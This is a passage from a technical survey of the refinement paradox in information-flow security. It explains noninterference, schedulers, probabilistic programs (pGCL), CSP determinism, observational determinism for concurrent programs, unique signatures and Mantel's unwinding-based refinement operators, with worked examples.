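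A programmer may legally refine the first command to `k := 0`, which makes v equal to h. The programmer never looked at the secret, but it leaks because an observer who has read the program knows the key.

The table compares this scheme with a program that displays the chosen bit. It gives the average number of bits revealed when h is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| How the program chooses the bit | Displays the bit | Displays h xor the bit |
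|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that gives 0 nine times in ten | 0 | 0.53 |
| Copy of h | 1 | 0 |

Displaying the bit is safe as long as the choice ignores h, even if everyone can predict the bit. Encryption also needs a key that the observer cannot predict. The biased coin keeps both keys possible and still reveals about half the secret, so a refinement can preserve both outcomes and still be insecure. Copying h into the key hides h from the observer but makes the message useless, because the receiver would already need to know h to decrypt it.

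### A scheduler that picks the next process

Designers usually treat scheduling as underspecification. They leave the order of processes open to avoid committing to a rule, so a machine that runs the processes in strict rotation is an acceptable implementation. But a proof of secrecy may depend on the order staying open.

*Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) describes a system in which one process sends a secret, either a or b, to one of three receivers. The scheduler decides which receiver gets it. The first receiver always announces a, the second always announces b, and the third announces whatever it received.

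| Receiver | Announcement if the secret is a | Announcement if the secret is b |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | a |
| Second | b | b |
| Third | a | b |

Either announcement can occur with either secret, so the system satisfies definitions that compare only the possible outcomes. But a scheduler that always picks the third receiver reveals the secret every time, without needing to look at it. Even a scheduler that picks each receiver with probability one third reveals about 0.08 bits when the two secrets are equally likely, because the announcement matches the secret two times in three.

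Alvim examines what the proof of secrecy assumes about the scheduler. Suppose the secret is a and the third receiver announces it. For b to remain possible, there must be a run in which the secret is b and the announcement is still a. In that run the scheduler has to pick the first receiver instead of the third. The scheduler must therefore help to hide the secret, and to do so it must know the secret. Alvim considers both assumptions too strong, especially if the scheduler may be working with the attacker.

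The opposite assumption, that a hostile scheduler can see the secret, is also unworkable. Such a scheduler could signal the secret through the order of visible events, so nearly every protocol would count as insecure. Alvim therefore restricts what schedulers can see. A global scheduler decides which process moves next, and it sees only non-secret events and which processes are ready. Each process makes its internal choices through a local scheduler, which sees only that process's history. Alvim also records which process made each move when comparing systems. The three-receiver system then fails, because an announcement by the third receiver differs between the two secrets.

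Alvim compares choosing a refinement to choosing a scheduler. An implementer has to settle every open choice in the specification, and a scheduler is a rule for settling them. On this view, refining `v :∈ {0, 1}` to `v := h` amounts to using a scheduler that can read h.

Whether a chooser sees the secret depends on the information available to the rule that makes the choice, including anything the programmer has built into it. A programmer can write `v := h` without knowing anybody's password, since the code can read h when it runs. If a programmer knows the secret but writes a rule that ignores it, the choice in `v :∈ {0, 1}` causes no leak.

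### Inference and deliberate signalling

So far the high user, who has access to the secrets, has been passive. McIver and Morgan distinguish two ways secrecy can fail. The low user may infer something about the high user's activities because what the low user sees depends on them. Or the high user may act as a "mole" who deliberately passes information to the low user in an agreed code.

Their example of inference is a file store in which no two files may share a name. A low user who tries to create a file gets an error if a high file already has that name, and so learns that the high file exists. The high user may not know this has happened.

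Signalling can defeat a system that hides every high input. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, discuss an example by Wittbold and Johnson in which a program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a bit x.
2. Show x to the high user.
3. Read a number y from the high user.
4. Show x xor (y mod 2) to the low user.

If the low user cannot predict x, they learn nothing about y from the output, since either output can occur whether y is odd or even. But a high user can send the bit z by entering z xor x, because the program then outputs x xor z xor x, which equals z. To send a 1, for instance, the high user enters 1 if x is 0, and 0 if x is 1. The low user receives 1 either way but cannot tell which bit the high user entered.

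The value z exists only in the high user's plan and is never an input to the program, so a definition that protects high inputs misses the leak. McIver and Morgan credit Roscoe with pointing out that definitions based on sequences of actions overlook signalling. They link signalling to the refinement paradox, because any open choice that a high user can influence may become a channel to the low user. They also cite Gavin Lowe's proposal to separate the choices a high user can control from those they cannot.

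### Refinement attacks

O'Neill and colleagues protect the high user's strategy, a function that determines the user's next input from everything that has happened on that user's channel so far. A program satisfies their basic form of noninterference if any sequence of events the low user might see with one high strategy is also possible with every other, given the same initial state and low user's strategy. The four-step program fails because one high strategy makes it show the low user only ones and another makes it show only zeros.

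The refinement paradox reappears in a program that reads h from the high user and shows the low user either 0 or 1, because the output may be a function of h. O'Neill and colleagues call it a "refinement attack" when someone settles the open choices of a seemingly secure program in a way that makes it insecure.

To exclude such attacks, they represent each way of settling the choices by a "refiner", which contains lists of zeros and ones written before the program starts. Whenever the program reaches an open choice between two commands, it takes the next number from a list and runs the first command for 0 or the second for 1. A program satisfies "noninterference under refinement" if it keeps the high strategy secret for every refiner, even when the low user knows the lists.

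High and low choices need separate lists. Suppose a program makes an extra, pointless choice when h is 0 and then chooses between outputs 0 and 1. If both choices use a single list that starts 1, 0, the extra choice uses up the 1 when h is 0, so the output is 0. When h is 1, there is no extra choice, so the output is 1. The program has revealed h through the number of choices it made. With separate lists, the extra choice doesn't affect the output.

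This condition allows the low user to see nondeterminism. The program that outputs either 0 or 1 may give different outputs in different executions, but it passes because, for any given refiner, the output is the same whatever the high user does. The encryption scheme fails if its key is an ordinary open choice, since a refiner that starts with 0 fixes the key at 0. It should fail, because the specification allows `k := 0`.

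This protection is limited, however, because the lists exist before the run starts, so a refiner cannot represent a choice that depends on the value of a variable. The condition therefore excludes the refinement `v := h` by assumption. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they cover choices made at compile time but not at run time. Anyone who relies on the condition must separately make sure that the scheduler or random-number generator does not depend on secret data.

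### Equal probabilities for every secret

Encryption needs a random choice with stated probabilities, and a definition of secrecy that takes them into account. Probabilistic noninterference requires every visible result to be equally likely whatever the secret is. For a program that starts from a known v and finishes with a visible result in v, this means

Pr(v = a | h = x) = Pr(v = a | h = y)

for every result a and every pair of secrets x and y. The condition holds exactly when the mutual information between h and v is zero for every initial distribution of h. For interactive programs, O'Neill and colleagues compare high strategies instead of secrets, and sequences of low events instead of values of v. Any remaining open choices follow the same refiner on both sides of the comparison.

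One of their programs outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if the high input is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Like the earlier program that displays a secret bit correctly 99 times in 100, it passes a test that ignores probabilities (here, noninterference under refinement) but fails the probabilistic condition.

The four-step program also fails, even if a fair coin determines x, because the high user sees x before replying and can adapt the reply to it. If the program no longer shows x to the high user, it passes, because each output then has probability one half whatever strategy the high user follows.

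O'Neill and colleagues provide a type system, a set of rules for checking programs automatically by tracking which variables may hold high data. Every program that passes is secure, but some secure programs fail, including the repaired four-step program. It fails because it computes its low output from a high input, which the rules forbid even though the coin hides that input.

### Why refinement cannot remove a coin toss

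McIver and Morgan use a programming notation called pGCL that has one symbol for open choices and another for random choices with stated probabilities. A pGCL program assigns each starting state a set of probability distributions over final states. Refinement may remove distributions from this set but not add any.

For `v :∈ {0, 1}`, the set contains every way of dividing the probability between 0 and 1. An implementer may keep any one of these distributions, and may keep a different one for each value of h, so `v := h` is a refinement. For a fair coin, the set contains only one distribution, one half for each value. Nothing can be removed from this set, so a fair coin's only refinement is itself.

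Refinement therefore preserves guaranteed probabilities. If every distribution in a set gives a given event a probability of at least p, so does every distribution in any subset.

*Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) uses this fact to analyse guessing attacks. Cock built a version of pGCL inside Isabelle/HOL, a tool for writing machine-checked proofs. One motivation was a routine that compares a guess with a secret text and takes longer the more leading characters match. An attacker can time the responses to improve later guesses. It may be impossible to guarantee that the attacker never succeeds, but it may still be possible to bound the probability of success.

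In Cock's simplest game, an open choice sets the secret h to 0 or 1, and then a fair coin sets the attacker's guess g to 0 or 1. The system remains secure if g differs from h. The calculation has two steps:

1. If h is 0, the guess is wrong with probability 1/2. If h is 1, the probability is also 1/2.
2. The open choice may produce either secret, so the guaranteed probability is the smaller of the two numbers, which is again 1/2.

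An implementer may refine the first command to `h := 0`, and the guarantee still holds. But replacing the coin toss with `g := h` is not a refinement, because it lowers the probability of security from 1/2 to 0.

If g were an open choice instead, the guaranteed probability would be 0 from the start, because `g := h` would be allowed. Cock considers it essential to use properties that survive refinement, so that people find insecure specifications like this one before implementing them.

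The order of the commands matters too. If the coin sets g first and the open choice then sets h, the guarantee falls to 0, even though the coin is still fair. An open choice in pGCL may depend on everything that has happened so far, including how the coin landed, so `h := g` becomes a legal refinement.

Cock also proves the standard result for the Monty Hall problem, a game in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door at random, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not have the prize behind it. The host has a choice of doors only if the contestant picked the door with the prize. A contestant who switches to the other closed door wins with probability at least 2/3, wherever the prize is and however the host chooses.

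These guarantees concern particular events and are weaker than probabilistic noninterference. Cock notes that proving g differs from h does not prove the two are unrelated. With only two possible secrets, a guess that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right. With many possible secrets, one wrong guess reveals very little, so the guarantee is more useful.

### Choosing without looking at the secret

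Specifying exact probabilities can be more than a designer wants. For `v :∈ {0, 1}`, it would be enough to let the implementer choose v in any way that does not look at h. McIver and Morgan consider adding a symbol for such a choice, but they show that it conflicts with familiar laws of programming:

1. Start with a choice of v that may not look at h. Putting `v := 0` in front of it changes nothing, because the choice overwrites v.
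2. Replace `v := 0` with `v := h; v := 0`, which leaves v with the same value.
3. Remove `v := 0` again, for the reason given in step 1. This leaves `v := h` followed by the choice.
4. The choice may look at v, so it may leave v unchanged. The result is `v := h`.

A choice that was not allowed to use h has become a copy of h, because it could use a variable that held h's value. To avoid this conclusion, McIver and Morgan give up the second step when h is hidden and v is visible. In their revised model, copying h into v reveals the secret, and overwriting v afterwards does not hide it again. As a result, `v := h; v := 0` is no longer equivalent to `v := 0`, and `v := h` no longer refines a choice that cannot use h. They describe the details of the model as complex and leave open whether it can be made practical.

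## Specifications that leave nothing open to the observer

An older remedy keeps the laws of programming unchanged and restricts specifications to those that leave open no choice affecting what the low observer sees. The refinement paradox requires such a choice, because it arises when the implementer makes the choice depend on the secret. According to McIver and Morgan, researchers defined noninterference in terms of determinism because high users might signal through open choices.

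Low determinism requires that the low inputs alone determine everything the low observer sees. For a program that ends by showing v, this is the all-pairs form of noninterference. Every refinement preserves this property because the property is subset-closed.

The command `v :∈ T` fails if T has more than one value, because two runs with the same start may end with different values of v. For the command to pass, the designer has to settle the choice in the specification, for instance with `v := 0`. A choice may stay open if it doesn't affect what the observer sees. If y is hidden, the program `y :∈ {−1, 1}; v := y × y` passes, because v is always 1.

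Low determinism is much stricter than generalized noninterference. When T has ten values, 1,023 refinements satisfy generalized noninterference, but only the ten constants satisfy low determinism. The other 1,013 are secure as they stand, but each has a further refinement that leaks.

### Accepting and refusing events

Many systems keep interacting with their users and never produce a final value of v. *Non-interference through Determinism* (Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf, 1994) formulated the remedy for such systems in CSP, a notation for communicating processes. In CSP, an event happens only if all the processes involved take part, so a system can block an event by refusing it.

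A "failure" in CSP is a pair (s, X), where s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may refuse after s. A process is deterministic if there is no trace s and event a for which it has both

- the trace s followed by a, and
- the failure (s, {a}).

*Confluence Thanks to Extensional Determinism* (Roscoe, 2006) explains that a deterministic process is either certain to accept an event after a given sequence of events or certain to refuse it. The process must also never get stuck in endless internal activity. A vending machine that lets the buyer choose tea or coffee is deterministic. If the machine picks the drink itself, it is nondeterministic, because after taking a coin it may accept a request for tea or refuse it.

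This definition avoids a long-running dispute. Ryan and Schneider argue in *Process Algebra and Non-interference* that noninterference has so many definitions because researchers disagree about when two nondeterministic processes are equivalent. Deterministic processes leave much less to dispute. Roscoe notes that the process notations CSP and CCS both treat two deterministic processes as equivalent exactly when they have the same traces.

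An implementation refines a specification in this model if every failure of the implementation is also a failure of the specification. This condition rules out some refinements that trace inclusion allows, because the implementation cannot refuse an event that the specification requires it to accept.

In Mantel's delivery firm example, suppose the specification guarantees that the van can leave at any time. A rule that the van must wait for an order is then not a refinement, because the system now refuses the departure at the start. If the specification only permits the van to leave, the rule is a refinement, but the specification already fails the determinism test because the neighbour may find the van either able or unable to leave.

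### Standing in for every high user

To find out what the low user can see, Roscoe and colleagues need to account for everything a high user might do. They run the system P alongside a process called Chaos, which may perform or refuse any high event at any moment, and then hide the high events. If H is the set of high events, the low user's view is

L(P) = (P ‖ Chaos) \ H,

where ‖ means that the two processes perform high events together and \ H hides those events. The system satisfies the condition if L(P) is deterministic.

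Suppose a low event l can happen only after a high event h. Chaos may perform h or refuse it, so the low user may find l available or blocked. The low user's view is therefore nondeterministic, and the system correctly fails, because the low user can detect h by trying l. If the designer also makes l available when h has not happened, the low user can always perform l, and the system passes.

This version of the test assumes that high users can refuse or delay every high event, which is not always true. Ryan and Schneider consider a system that performs a low event, sounds an alarm for the high user, and then allows a second low event. A high user who could block the alarm could send a message by delaying the second event, but if the alarm always sounds, the low user learns nothing from it about what the high user has done. The test can handle such unavoidable events by letting them happen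 as soon as they are possible.

### Why no refinement can leak

Suppose P satisfies the condition and Q refines P. The proof that Q is also secure has three steps:

1. CSP's operations preserve refinement. Running each system alongside Chaos and hiding the high events therefore gives a view L(Q) that refines L(P).
2. L(Q) has all the traces of L(P). If not, there would be a trace s that both can perform and an event a that only L(P) can perform next. L(Q) would have to refuse a after s, so (s, {a}) would be a failure of L(Q), and therefore of L(P). But L(P) can also accept a after s, which contradicts its determinism.
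3. L(Q) is deterministic, because any conflict between accepting and refusing an event would also occur in L(P). The two views have the same traces, so they are equivalent.

The low user thus has the same view of Q as of P. An implementer may change how the system works internally, or what high users see, but not what the low user sees.

A similar argument shows that the condition guarantees secrecy. Any high user is a refinement of Chaos, so replacing Chaos with that user refines the low view. A deterministic view has no refinement except itself, so every high user produces the same low view, including one who adapts to what they see in order to signal, like the user who defeated Wittbold and Johnson's four-step program.

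The process corresponding to `v :∈ {0, 1}` picks a value and displays it. At the start, it may accept the event "display 0", or refuse it because it has picked 1. The low view is therefore nondeterministic, so the specification itself fails, whether or not `v := h` is proposed as an implementation.

A designer can run this check automatically with FDR, a tool for checking CSP models, which Ryan notes has a built-in test for determinism. If a model passes, its refinements need no further proof of secrecy, which removes the repeated work that troubled Mantel and Bibighaus. The guarantee does not cover response times or anything else the model leaves out.

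### Observational determinism for concurrent programs

In *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, Zdancewic and Myers (2003) apply the same remedy to multithreaded programs with shared memory. If the low observer cannot distinguish two starting states, every run from the first must look the same to that observer as every run from the second. They call this condition low-security observational determinism.

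One of their examples has three threads, each with a single assignment. In the present notation, with h equal to 0 or 1, it reads

`v := 0 ‖ v := 1 ‖ v := h`.

Either final value of v is possible whatever the secret h is, so the program satisfies generalized noninterference. But if the three assignments run in a random order, the final value of v equals h two-thirds of the time. Observational determinism rules the program out because v can end with different values.

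It also rules out `v := 0 ‖ v := 1`, which doesn't mention h. Zdancewic and Myers defend this with an example about the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The code for one of the assignments might occupy the same part of the cache as another program's data. If that program uses its data only when a secret bit is 1, the secret can affect which assignment finishes last. They report that researchers have demonstrated such attacks.

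Forbidding every visible difference in timing would make parallel programs nearly impossible to write. Zdancewic and Myers therefore compare the history of each memory location separately. The program `v := 0 ‖ w := 1` passes even if both variables are visible and the assignments can happen in either order, since v can only become 0 and w can only become 1.

Another thread could still detect the order by reading v and w at the right moment. To prevent this, Zdancewic and Myers also require programs to be free of races. A race occurs when two threads use the same location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. They consider this a modest restriction because programmers rarely create races on purpose.

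Races can turn a difference in timing into a difference in data, as in this program:

`y := 1; (((if h = 1 then wait 100); y := 0) ‖ (wait 50; v := y))`

If h is 1, the second thread usually reads y before the first thread changes it, so v becomes 1. If h is 0, the first thread has usually set y to 0 already, so v becomes 0. The race on y makes the program unacceptable.

Zdancewic and Myers accept a single thread that waits when h is 1 and then sets v to 0, even though someone with a clock could learn h from the delay. They leave delays that only an outsider can measure to other defences, such as padding a program's total running time. They also tolerate a program that reveals a bit by failing to finish.

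The checking method combines a type system that tracks the flow of high data with a separate analysis that looks for races. A crude race analysis is safe but restrictive. If it assumes that any thread might use any location, the program has to run sequentially.

Later researchers have varied the definition. *Stateless Code Model Checking of Information Flow Security* (2016) cites a theorem with a stricter condition that compares the sequence of values in low memory as a whole. A program is secure under every scheduling policy if all runs that start with the same low values give the same sequence, ignoring repetitions. The program `v := 0 ‖ w := 1` may now fail, because the order of the two changes counts as visible.

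### Secure systems that the condition rejects

A system fails low determinism if its visible behaviour varies, whatever causes the variation. Suppose an office sends two public documents to a public printer and does not specify which prints first. The system handles no secrets, but it fails because the observer may see either order.

Encryption is the more serious case, and Ryan calls it the classic example. In the one-bit scheme `v := h xor k`, a key k chosen by a fair coin flip keeps h perfectly secret from an observer who sees only v. The scheme still fails the requirement, because two runs with the same h can produce different values of v. This is true even in pGCL, where no refinement can replace the fair coin with a constant.

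Ryan and Schneider accept that requiring determinism is too strong for a large class of systems, and they choose a definition according to what the implementer may do. If the implementation is certain to keep the random choices, a weaker definition that compares the possible outcomes for every high strategy is enough to establish secrecy, leaving probabilities aside. If an implementer might remove those choices or build a poor random-number generator, determinism is the safer requirement.

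Ryan and Schneider recommend handling the cipher separately. Engineers would use arguments from outside the model to show that the key stream is unpredictable and independent of the rest of the system, then analyse everything else in the usual way. Ryan and Schneider doubt that a theory covering all the kinds of choice at once would be simple enough to use.

One way to do this is to replace every 0 and 1 of the encrypted message with the same symbol before checking the low view. The low user then sees a message's length but not its contents. The replacement has to match the cipher, because some ciphers encrypt identical blocks of text identically. An observer can then tell when a block repeats, and a model that uses a single symbol would hide this leak from the designer.

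Ryan also proposes a compromise that keeps more of the determinism test. The designer hides the high events but leaves the system's internal choices visible, gives each a distinct label, and requires this view to be deterministic. Low results may then vary, as long as the internal choices account for all the variation. A program that displays the result of a fair coin toss passes, because the toss determines v.

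The one-bit cipher fails the determinism test if k is the visible choice, because v equals h whenever k is 0. It passes if the designer rewrites it so that the coin sets v and the program computes k as h xor v. Each combination of h, k and v has the same probability in both versions, as long as the coin is fair and the high user chooses h without seeing k. The determinism test cannot establish either condition, so the cipher still needs a separate security argument.

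The case for rejecting visible scheduling is stronger. In the lecture notes *Secure Typed Languages*, Meyers (2019) argues that programs like `v := 0 ‖ v := 1` should be rejected because the order of events could correlate with a secret. Meyers cites Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that extract secrets through side effects of how processors execute instructions, and also points out that programmers can still split a task into independent parts and run them in parallel.

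This reply justifies caution when nobody knows what influences the scheduler, but it does not show that the printer leaks anything. A designer who can establish that secrets do not affect the scheduler has no reason to fix the order. Sun and colleagues instead leave scheduling open in their operating-system model, assume that it is independent of secrets, and exclude timing from what the observer can see. Their proof therefore depends on an assumption about the scheduler that observational determinism does not require.

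*Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (2016) relaxes observational determinism to permit certain kinds of nondeterminism at any point in a run, even when their outcomes are impossible to know in advance. Such a rule can accommodate harmless variation, but someone has to justify each kind of nondeterminism it permits.

### When some information has to get out

Guttman agrees that determinism eliminates the refinement paradox, but he objects to the goal, because few designers want a system in which one group of users has no effect on what another group sees. For example, a password checker has to reveal whether a guess is correct, and that answer depends on the secret password. The checker would also violate generalized noninterference, so this objection is not specific to determinism.

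Guttman distinguishes two ways of allowing a limited flow. One is to name who can release information, such as an officer who reviews secret files before publication. Roscoe and Michael Goldsmith showed that determinism works well for this kind of policy. The designer hides the secret source, holds the officer's behaviour fixed, and checks that the public's view is deterministic. Any variation in what the public sees must then come from the officer's decisions.

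A policy may instead limit what people can learn. In Guttman's example, a president's food buyer should be able to find out what the president had for breakfast, to restock the larder, but not whom she vetted for a court vacancy. Guttman says the determinism approach does not seem to explain such policies.

In simple cases, an all-pairs condition can express such a limit. Suppose the observer may learn only whether h is odd or even. The designer can require that any two runs with the same starting v and the same parity of h end with the same v. The program `v := h mod 2` passes, and `v := h` fails if h can take more than two values. The condition still compares every pair of runs, so refinement preserves it. It becomes harder to state when the permitted information depends on a long series of questions and answers, as in the database that Guttman studies next.

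### Signatures with only one valid answer

Cryptographers use the same remedy for digital signatures. A signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a message. In many schemes, each message has a large number of valid signatures, and the signing device picks one by generating a random number.

A dishonest manufacturer can exploit this open choice by programming the device to generate signatures until the last bit of one matches the next bit of the private key, and then release that signature. This takes two attempts on average. Every signature is valid, but an accomplice who collects 256 of them can recover a 256-bit key. Requiring the device to calculate its random number by a fixed rule does not help much if checking the rule requires the private key.

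A unique signature scheme has exactly one valid signature for each public key and message. Both are low inputs, so they determine the low output, and every device that produces a valid signature produces the same one. In a toy version of RSA, the signature on a message m is the number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves remainder m when divided by 33. For m = 4, the only valid signature is 16 (16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4). The checker has to enforce the range, since otherwise 49 would also be valid and the device could again choose which signature to output.

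The device uses the private key to find the signature, but the signature contains no information beyond what is in the public key and the message. Someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every number in the range. With keys of realistic size, this search would take far too long, so a valid signature shows that the signer used the private key. Canonical output formats for language models apply the same principle by allowing only one way to write each answer.

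Uniqueness covers only the content of the signature. If the specification lets the device refuse some requests, a manufacturer can make it refuse whenever the next bit of the key is 1. Such a specification is not deterministic under CSP's definition, because the user cannot be certain whether the device will accept a request or refuse it.

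## Refinement rules that preserve a chosen security property

The specification `v :∈ {0, 1}` keeps h secret, but it fails low determinism because one of its refinements leaks h. A developer could instead accept the specification and reject that refinement. Banks (2012), in *On Confidentiality and Formal Methods*, sorts most published remedies into these two groups. Some researchers consider only security requirements that every refinement preserves, while others tighten the definition of refinement. The second approach allows visible nondeterminism, but developers then need a practical way to tell which refinements are safe.

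### Early attempts

In 1991, Graham-Cumming and Sanders studied data refinement, which changes how a system stores its state, for instance by keeping a queue in an array. Mantel explains that their method groups the states that a low user cannot tell apart, and requires each group in the specification to correspond to a group in the implementation. The two systems may have very different groups, and Graham-Cumming and Sanders gave no efficient way to prove the correspondence. Their method also doesn't cover refinements that settle open choices by removing events, which is how the paradox arises.

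A year later, Colin O'Halloran treated functional requirements as an upper limit on a system's behaviour and confidentiality requirements as a lower limit. For `v :∈ {0, 1}`, the upper limit is the set of four permitted runs. The lower limit requires an implementation that keeps the run (1, 1) to also keep (0, 1), which hides it. According to Mantel, O'Halloran offered no efficient method for staying between the limits, so designers apparently had to prove confidentiality again after each refinement.

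In 1989, Jacob proposed refining a specification until it was ready to implement, and only then deleting traces to make it secure for one group of users after another. Mantel objects that this process may never end, and that the system it produces may be useless.

### Checking security one step at a time

Mantel's own method starts from the perfect security property, which Zakinthinos and Lee proposed in 1997. Let τ|L stand for the trace τ with its high events deleted. A set of traces Tr satisfies the property if:

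1. For every trace τ in Tr, τ|L is also in Tr.
2. If Tr contains βα and βh, where h is a high event and α contains only low events, then Tr also contains βhα.

Together they stop the low user from working out whether a possible high event has happened.

Both requirements concern whole traces, and even a small system can have a huge number of them. Unwinding conditions are checks on single steps that together imply the requirement on whole traces. In *Formalization of security*, Barthe (2026) credits the technique to a follow-up paper by Goguen and Meseguer. In *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties*, Mantel (2000) extended it to a large class of security properties for nondeterministic systems.

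To use unwinding conditions, a designer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them, and decides which states count as equivalent for the low user. For the perfect security property, Mantel requires two things:

- If a high event leads from a reachable state s to a state t, then s and t are equivalent.
- If s and t are equivalent and a low event leads from s to s′, then the same event leads from t to a state equivalent to s′.

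These conditions guarantee the first requirement of the perfect security property because any run can be copied without its high events. When the original run performs a high event, the copy stays where it is, and by the first condition the two are still in equivalent states. When the original performs a low event, the second condition lets the copy do the same, so the copy reaches the end. The conditions also guarantee the second requirement. If h can happen after β, the states before and after h are equivalent, so any series of low events that was possible before h is still possible after it.

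In the example with low events l₁ and l₂ and one high event h, a state records which events have happened, so there are eight states. Two states are equivalent if they differ only in whether h has happened. The system has twelve steps, four high and eight low. Each high step leads to an equivalent state, and each low step has a matching step from the equivalent state, so the specification is secure.

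Checking steps instead of traces saves little work with three events, but the saving grows quickly as the number of events increases. If eleven events may each happen at most once, in any order, there are more than 108 million traces but only 11,264 steps.

### Mantel's two operators

The delivery firm's rule, which lets the van leave (l₂) only after an ordinary order (l₁) or a confidential one (h), breaks the unwinding condition on low events. The starting state and the state after h are equivalent, but under the rule l₂ is possible only in the second.

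Mantel provides two operators that repair such a refinement. The designer lists the steps to remove, each consisting of a state and an event, and the operator adjusts the list so that both unwinding conditions still hold. Both operators remove every high step on the list, because removing a high step cannot break either condition. They differ in how they treat low events:

- The strict operator removes a listed event from the listed state and from every equivalent state.
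- The lenient operator removes a listed event only if the list covers every equivalent state in which the event is possible.

In Mantel's example, the designer's list has three entries. The first removes l₂ from the starting state. The other two remove l₁ and h from the state in which only l₂ has happened, because the system can no longer reach that state.

The strict operator removes l₂ from the state after h as well, so the van can leave only after an ordinary order. It also removes l₁ from the state in which h and l₂ have happened, though the system can no longer reach that state. The lenient operator keeps l₂ in the starting state, because l₂ is still possible in the equivalent state after h and the list does not include that step. It keeps l₁ for the same reason. It removes only one step, h after l₂ alone.

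| Version | When the van may leave | Traces | Perfect security property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specification | At any time | 16 | Holds |
| Designer's rule | After an ordinary or confidential order | 11 | Fails |
| Strict operator | After an ordinary order | 9 | Holds |
| Lenient operator | At any time | 14 | Holds |

Neither operator gives the designer the rule they wanted, because that rule leaks. The strict operator goes further than the designer asked. The lenient operator still lets the van leave and enforces only a side effect of the request. If the van leaves before any order arrives, the firm can't take a confidential order until an ordinary one comes in. If the designer had listed only the first step, the strict operator would still have left nine traces, while the lenient operator would have changed nothing.

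Both operators only remove behaviour, so they also preserve every trace property of the specification. A designer can start dealing with secrecy at any stage of development by proving the unwinding conditions, and use the operators from then on.

### In what sense the operators are optimal

Mantel proves that, under some assumptions about the designer's list, each operator makes the smallest possible adjustment. The strict operator removes every step on the list and keeps as many other steps as the unwinding conditions allow. The lenient operator removes only steps on the list, and as many of them as the conditions allow.

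This result requires the designer to treat as few states as possible as equivalent. Suppose the van can leave on Saturdays and Sundays, and everyone knows what day it is. The two days allow the same low events, so a designer could treat them as equivalent without breaking the unwinding conditions. But if the designer then uses the strict operator to remove Sunday departures, it will remove Saturday departures too. No high event turns a Saturday into a Sunday, so the smallest equivalence treats the days as different, and the operator removes only the Sunday departures.

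Mantel proves that a smallest equivalence exists whenever any equivalence satisfies the conditions, but does not show how to construct it in practice. A refinement can also make the current equivalence larger than necessary. For example, after the strict operator has changed the delivery system, the system can no longer reach the states in which the van left before an ordinary order, so the designer no longer needs to count them as equivalent. The designer could recalculate the equivalence after each refinement, but this would take extra work. Mantel did not know whether skipping it would cause real problems, because few case studies were available.

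Optimality also applies only to a single refinement, not to the whole development. It does not guarantee a useful system, because the strict operator may have to remove steps the customer needs.

In a system with several observers, a change that protects a secret from one observer may expose a secret to another, as Jacob had already noted. Mantel therefore handles all observers together. If one observer can't distinguish state s from t, and another can't distinguish t from u, a refinement that removes an event from s must also remove it from t and u when both observers can see that event.

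Similar operators work for other security properties that have suitable unwinding conditions. Forward correctability, for example, requires a system to accept every input in every state, so its operator ignores any request to remove an input.

### Windows for what an observer may see

Mantel's operators account for which events are possible but not how probable they are, and they assume that the specification and implementation use the same events. In 2001, Heisel and colleagues proposed a definition that drops both restrictions. They give each system a "window", a channel that carries everything an observer can see. The specification's window shows what the observer is allowed to see, while the implementation's window shows what the developer cannot hide.

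Their example is a sender who transmits messages to a receiver over an untrusted network. The specification's window shows only the length of each message. A real network exposes all the data it carries, so the implementation's window must show the full encrypted message, or ciphertext. The extra data matters only if it reveals something about the message besides its length.

A translation between the two levels relates each abstract run to the concrete runs that can represent it. The implementation is a confidentiality-preserving refinement if it meets two conditions. It must be an ordinary refinement once its data has been translated. And for any abstract runs r and s that look the same through the abstract window, and any concrete run t,

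The observer is equally likely to see the same as in t whether the system is carrying out r or s.

Suppose r and s are two messages of the same length, and the system can encrypt either one as ciphertext A or B. If it encrypts r as A with probability 0.4, it must also encrypt s as A with probability 0.4. If it encrypted s as A with probability 0.5 instead, an observer who initially thought the messages equally likely would lower the probability of r from 0.5 to about 0.44 after seeing A.

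Heisel and colleagues argue that the second condition is both necessary and sufficient for preserving confidentiality. An observation changes the odds between the runs exactly when it is more probable under one than the other. Checking only whether each ciphertext is possible for each message would not distinguish a probability of 0.4 from one of 0.5.

### Encrypting the network

In the implementation, the sender picks a new random key for each message and gives it to the receiver over a secure channel. The condition then simplifies to a requirement on the cipher that, for any two messages of the same length, a random key be equally likely to turn either one into a given ciphertext. If exactly one key turns each message into each ciphertext, this means all keys must be equally likely.

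The one-bit cipher `v := h xor k` meets this requirement if a fair coin sets k. It fails if k is 0 with probability 0.9, because the ciphertext v is then 0 with probability 0.9 when the message h is 0 and with probability 0.1 when h is 1.

The exact condition also excludes ciphers that use a short key for long messages. With fewer keys than messages, some ciphertexts can come from only some of the messages. These ciphers rely on attackers not having enough time to try every key, and the condition does not account for computing time.

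Windows also help with data that the specification leaves out. In Lamport and Schneider's example, a letter on a screen is slightly brighter when a secret bit is 1. The abstract window could show characters, and the concrete window could show pixels. The program then fails, because the probability of a bright letter is 0 when the secret bit is 0 and 1 when it is 1.

Designers still have to identify everything the concrete window should show. Heisel and colleagues point out that CSP, the notation they use, cannot express response times or the use of computing resources, although their definitions should carry over to notations that can.

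Omitting something from the abstract window is safer than omitting something from the list of secrets that Jürjens's method asks designers to write. The abstract window lists what may become public, so an omission makes the specification stricter than necessary, whereas a secret omitted from Jürjens's list may be left unprotected.

### Replacing one part of a larger system

Confidentiality-preserving refinement is transitive, so developers can refine a system in several steps. But a refinement that preserves confidentiality in one component may not preserve it in the whole system. *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional – Sometimes* (Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, 2002) gives a counterexample in which one component passes an auxiliary value to a second component, which displays it.

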